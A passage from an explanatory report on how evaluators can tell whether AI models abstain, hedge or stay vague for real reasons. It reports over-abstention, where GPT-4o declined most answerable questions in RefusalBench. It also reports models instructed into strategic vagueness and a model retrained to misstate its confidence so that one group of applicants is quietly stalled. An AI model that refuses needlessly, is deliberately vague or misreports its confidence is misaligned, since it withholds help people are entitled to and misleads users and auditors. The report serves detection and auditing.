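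If half of the questions had a valid option, as the paper assumes when it calculates the score for guessing, the published figures imply that Astra got about 34% of those questions right and 3% wrong. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which abstained on only 1.1% of all questions, got about 58% of them right. Astra was therefore far more reliable when it answered. It also abstained on about three quarters of the questions without a valid option, where Sol nearly always picked a wrong one. But someone comparing how much Arctic science the models had learned might wrongly rank Sol first, because only a forced-answer test could show how many of the skipped questions Astra would have got right.

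### Starting from questions the model can answer

Another way to detect over-abstention is to start with questions that the models have already answered correctly. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer from a supplied text, using 100 questions that every leading model in the study had got right. Language models then altered the question or the text in one of 176 ways, for example by adding a contradiction, removing a necessary fact or making a name ambiguous. Each alteration came in three strengths. A competent model should still answer despite the mildest, but it should abstain (the paper says "refuse") on the other two.

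GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. An evaluator who looked only at the first figure would have considered it unusually careful. The three strengths were about equally common in the test, so at least roughly a quarter of its abstentions were needless.

Among the other models, too, those that missed fewer necessary abstentions tended to decline more answerable questions (correlation −0.78), so evaluators can't interpret either rate without the other.

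This design needs no forced answers, but it gives weaker evidence about what a model knows. GPT-4o had answered the original questions, not the altered ones, and a mild alteration might have confused it. Some of the alterations may also have been faulty, since a human expert approved 93.1% of a sample. Forcing GPT-4o to answer the questions it declined would separate confusion from excessive caution.

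### Changing the stated penalty

The evaluator can also repeat the test with different penalties in the instructions. The table shows what each model would gain or lose by answering the 400 questions.

| Stated penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 352 |
| 1 | −120 | 304 |
| 3 | −640 | 208 |
| 9 | −2,200 | −80 |

If both models accurately judged their chances of being right, A would answer everything at a penalty of 0 and abstain on the 400 questions at every other penalty, while B would start abstaining on them only at 9. If B still abstains on 400 questions when wrong answers carry no penalty, the stated scoring can't be the reason. B may have learned the habit from a penalty during training.

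This test shows whether a model's caution fits the stakes, and at a penalty of 0 it works as a mild forced-answer test. Its main weakness is that many models hardly respond to a stated penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues found. If a model's results stay flat across penalties, the test shows only that the model does not respond to the stated penalty. For example, a model that always behaved as if the penalty were 3 would give flat results, but its abstentions would still be right whenever the penalty really was 3.

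Coverage can also change as expected even though the model is skipping questions it could have answered correctly. The evaluator should plot selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions the model answers, next to coverage. If coverage falls from 100% to 60% and selective accuracy barely rises, the model is skipping questions it would have got right at nearly the same rate as questions it would have got wrong.

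### Asking for the reason

A model's stated reason for abstaining is often wrong. In *RefusalBench*, models had to choose among six reasons, such as ambiguity, contradiction or missing information. GPT-4o was very good at noticing that something was wrong, but it named the right fault only 54.1% of the time. Across all the models, "missing information" made up a quarter of all responses, and models often chose it when the question was actually ambiguous or asked for more detail than the text contained.

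Evaluators can't tell whether a model was right to abstain just by judging whether its stated reason is wrong or plausible. They can learn more by testing the reason. If the model says that a question lacks a necessary fact, the evaluator can supply the fact and ask again. If the model then answers, its reason has some support, but if it still abstains, the reason was false or incomplete.

Asking a second time may itself prompt the model to answer. As a control, the evaluator could repeat some of the questions with an irrelevant fact added instead of the missing one. If the model answers these as often as the questions that supply the missing fact, the lack of that fact was not why it didn't answer at first.

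### Whether hedged answers contain more errors

The basic check for hedges is to compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. Suppose a model hedges 200 of its 600 answers. If 20 of the hedged answers and 40 of the 400 unhedged ones are wrong, both groups have an error rate of 10%, and the hedges don't help the reader spot errors, as in the medical benchmark *MRI-Eval*. If 50 of the 60 errors are in the hedged group, the error rates are 25% for hedged answers and 2.5% for unhedged ones, and the hedges are a useful warning.

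It would help evaluators to know what confidence each phrase stands for. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tried to work this out with 13 models on 11 datasets. They sampled several answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the sentence containing the hedge. When fewer answers contradicted it, they took the model to be more confident in that sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", so a model that used the words differently from people could still do well if it used them consistently.

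Most of the models were not very consistent in how confident they were when they used a given phrase. The confidence behind a phrase on one dataset predicted the confidence behind it on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a 0-to-1 scale. The error rose to 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different dataset. Confidence also differed little from one phrase to another.

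The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, looked more stable across datasets mainly because the difference between hedging and not hedging carried over. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between datasets was 0.88 when the ranking included sentences with no hedge, but only 0.27 without them. An evaluator can therefore rely more on comparing hedged answers with plain ones, topic by topic, than on trying to learn what a model means by "perhaps". Liu and Cohan measured whether a model agreed with itself, not whether it was right, so evaluators still need to compare error rates.

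### Graders that penalize hedging

The grader can make this comparison unreliable. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether language models used as judges mark an answer differently when only its tone changes. The researchers took answers that people had already graded and added either a confident phrase or a doubtful one, such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges also received the reference answer.

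When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions and only 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than the plain ones. Human graders were about equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%).

The judge's bias against expressions of doubt was large enough to reverse a ranking. In a head-to-head comparison judged by Llama 3 70B, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added phrases expressing doubt to its answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

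These judges are old, but the problem matters because it can make useless hedges look informative. Suppose 10% of B's answers are wrong, whether or not it hedges. GPT-4o rejected 7.3% of correct plain answers and 26.3% of correct hedged ones, and it wrongly accepted some incorrect answers of both kinds. At those rates, it would mark about 15% of B's plain answers and about 33% of its hedged answers wrong. The evaluator would conclude that B hedges when it is likely to be wrong, although the grader's errors caused the whole difference.

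*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives some further evidence of this bias from language models that rated answers to job interview questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said they try to take feedback constructively and see it as a chance to grow. Llama 3.3 70B gave a 2 to one who said they try to understand different perspectives in a conflict. The reasons given for the low scores were that the answers were too general or lacked detail. That may be fair for a single sentence, so these examples are weaker evidence than EMBER's matched pairs. A simple safeguard is to have the grader mark each answer again with the hedges removed and see whether the verdict changes.

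### Detecting vagueness

A vague reply may contain no recognisable hedge and no false statement, and few benchmarks test for such replies. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks related to misleading output and found that all test for false statements and 18% test for omissions. Only three address true but misleading statements, and none focuses mainly on them.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models acting as judges can detect "strategic vagueness" and nine other kinds of hidden manipulation. The researchers instructed two small models to reply evasively to questions on a chosen topic, such as AI, and normally to everything else. They knew which replies were evasive, so they could count how many each judge missed. The judges got a description of vagueness, a list of all ten kinds of manipulation, or only a general request to look for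 manipulation.

| Judge | Missed, told to look for vagueness | Missed, given all ten kinds | Missed, general request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 41% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 97% | 99.5% |
| o3 | 51% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | not tested | 12% |

GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1 but missed more. Claude Opus 4 seems to have done well even with the general request and no description, but it also flagged 29% of the normal replies. If 5% of a model's replies were vague, only about one in seven of Claude's flags would be correct. With the description, its false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, and about nine in ten flags would be correct. The nine-in-ten figure is rough because it rests on a single false alarm in about 200 normal replies.

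The poor results in the last column are partly a matter of definition, since a judge looking for manipulation may reasonably consider a vague reply harmless. People found this category difficult too. Agreement among three human annotators was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, and was lower for only one of the other nine categories.

An evaluator who suspects vagueness should describe it to the grader and check a sample of replies by hand. Even a perfect grader could establish only that a reply was vague, not that the model was holding something back, because a model with nothing more to offer might write the same words. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to ask for the specific figure, name or recommendation that the reply left out, and mark the result like any other forced answer.

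### Stated confidence can follow the decision to abstain

Suppose B also reports about 40% confidence on each question it skips. Kumaran's experiment suggests that this agreement between B's stated confidence and its behaviour is weaker evidence of real uncertainty than it seems.

The models rated their confidence after each answer, before any mention of abstaining. Kumaran measured how well these ratings predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would later withhold it. For the four models without a chain of thought, a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one in 51% to 68% of random pairs (chance would give 50%). Across eight models and several sets of questions, the ratings separated answers a model would give from those it would withhold more often than they separated right answers from wrong ones, by an average of 16 percentage points.

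Stated confidence predicts abstention better than correctness partly for an innocent reason. If a model withholds every answer with a confidence below some cut-off, its confidence will predict its abstentions almost perfectly, even if that confidence is only a rough guide to whether its answers are correct. To test this, Kumaran used the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, which predicted correctness better (62% to 80% of pairs). He removed from the stated confidence everything that these probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted abstention, in a median of 64% of pairs, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 49%.

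The ratings therefore seem to contain information about whether a model will answer that is unrelated to whether it is right. This conclusion depends on the option probabilities being a good measure of what the model knows. They were a poor measure for the models that reasoned before answering, although those models showed about as large a gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness.

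The evaluator can't use B's stated confidence of 40% to show that B abstained out of real uncertainty, since the same habit may have produced both the low confidence and the abstentions. The evaluator has to compare the 40% with B's accuracy when forced to answer, which was 88%.

### Reading internal states

Kumaran also trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it answered. One probe predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer and was right in 94% of random pairs. The other predicted whether the answer was correct and was right in only 66%. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity.

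These results are less useful to an evaluator than the 94% suggests, because an evaluator can already see whether a model abstains. It is harder to tell whether the model would have answered correctly, and the probe did no better at predicting that than a combination of the model's stated confidence and its option probabilities.

A probe may not reveal why a model abstains. In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found separate internal patterns for abstentions caused by ambiguous questions, by missing knowledge and by safety concerns. But strengthening or weakening any one pattern also changed how often the model abstained for the other two reasons, so the patterns must have something in common. An evaluator who detects the common part can tell that the model is about to abstain, but learns little about why.

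Itai and colleagues built their probe from pairs of questions that were identical except for the detail that made one of them unanswerable. When they used unrelated sets of questions instead, the patterns had consistently weaker effects, probably because they also captured differences in subject and style. All these methods need access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

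### An institution that makes its model look unsure

In the cases so far, false uncertainty could arise without anyone wanting it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers an institution that wants it. A lender might want to turn away a certain group of applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model approves or declines applications and sends those with low-confidence predictions to a slow manual review. If the lender makes the model report low confidence for that group, those applicants will face delays and extra demands until many give up, and the lender can describe this as caution.

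The researchers used further training to lower a model's confidence for a chosen group on several datasets.

| Task | Group made to look uncertain | Share of data | Accuracy for the group, before and after | Overall calibration error, before and after | Gap in the affected band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
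| Predicting income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Estimating age from photos | White men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Classifying photos of objects | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing, but the manipulation shows up in calibration.

To measure calibration, the auditor runs the model on cases with known outcomes and sorts the predictions into bands by confidence, such as 50% to 60%. In each band, the auditor compares the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

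A small group may barely affect that average. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 applicants, and the model is 60% confident about 20 of them but right about 94% of the time. If the rest of its predictions are well calibrated, the group adds only 20/1,000 × 0.34, or about 0.007, to the overall error. The auditor therefore sets a separate limit for each band. In a band containing only those 20 people, the gap is 0.34. If the band also holds 40 applicants for whom the model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.11, which is still easy to see.

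At least for the willow trees, the overall error in the table rose more than the size of the group can explain. It rose by 0.116, but changing the confidence of 1% of the cases can move it by 0.02 at most. The extra training probably also disturbed the model's calibration on other pictures. A more careful manipulator might cause a smaller rise in the overall error.

### Proving that the scores are real

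A lender could cheat by giving the auditor invented scores or running the reference set through a different model. Even an honest lender might refuse to hand over its model to protect a trade secret. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The lender first commits to its model, which fixes the model without disclosing it. For every case in the reference set, it then proves that the confidence score came from the committed model. It sorts the cases into bands and compares confidence with accuracy under the same protection. The auditor learns only whether every band was within the limit. The lender can't falsify the result, but the audit tests the wrong model unless the lender also uses the committed one for its real customers.

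The time a proof takes depends on the size of the model. For the small loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so a reference set of 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the model that estimated ages, *Confidential Guardian* gives a time of 333 seconds per photo, or almost four days for 1,000. Large language models are far bigger than either, and the paper did not test any.

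The audit also depends heavily on the reference set. In experiments, removing members of the targeted group from this set made the manipulation harder to detect, and with none left, the audit cannot measure it at all. The auditor doesn't know which group a lender might have targeted, which could be as specific as young applicants with low credit scores who want to renovate. A reference set that represents the population well on average may contain very few of them. The lender could supply the data more cheaply, but the auditor would have to trust it not to leave the group out.

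Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to an investigation. It doesn't prove tampering, because models are often badly calibrated by accident.

A system can also pass this test and still abstain when it should answer. If B had accurately reported 88% confidence on the 400 questions it skipped, no confidence band would show a calibration gap. But B would still have abstained well above the 75% threshold, so the auditor also has to check the confidence level below which a system actually stops answering.
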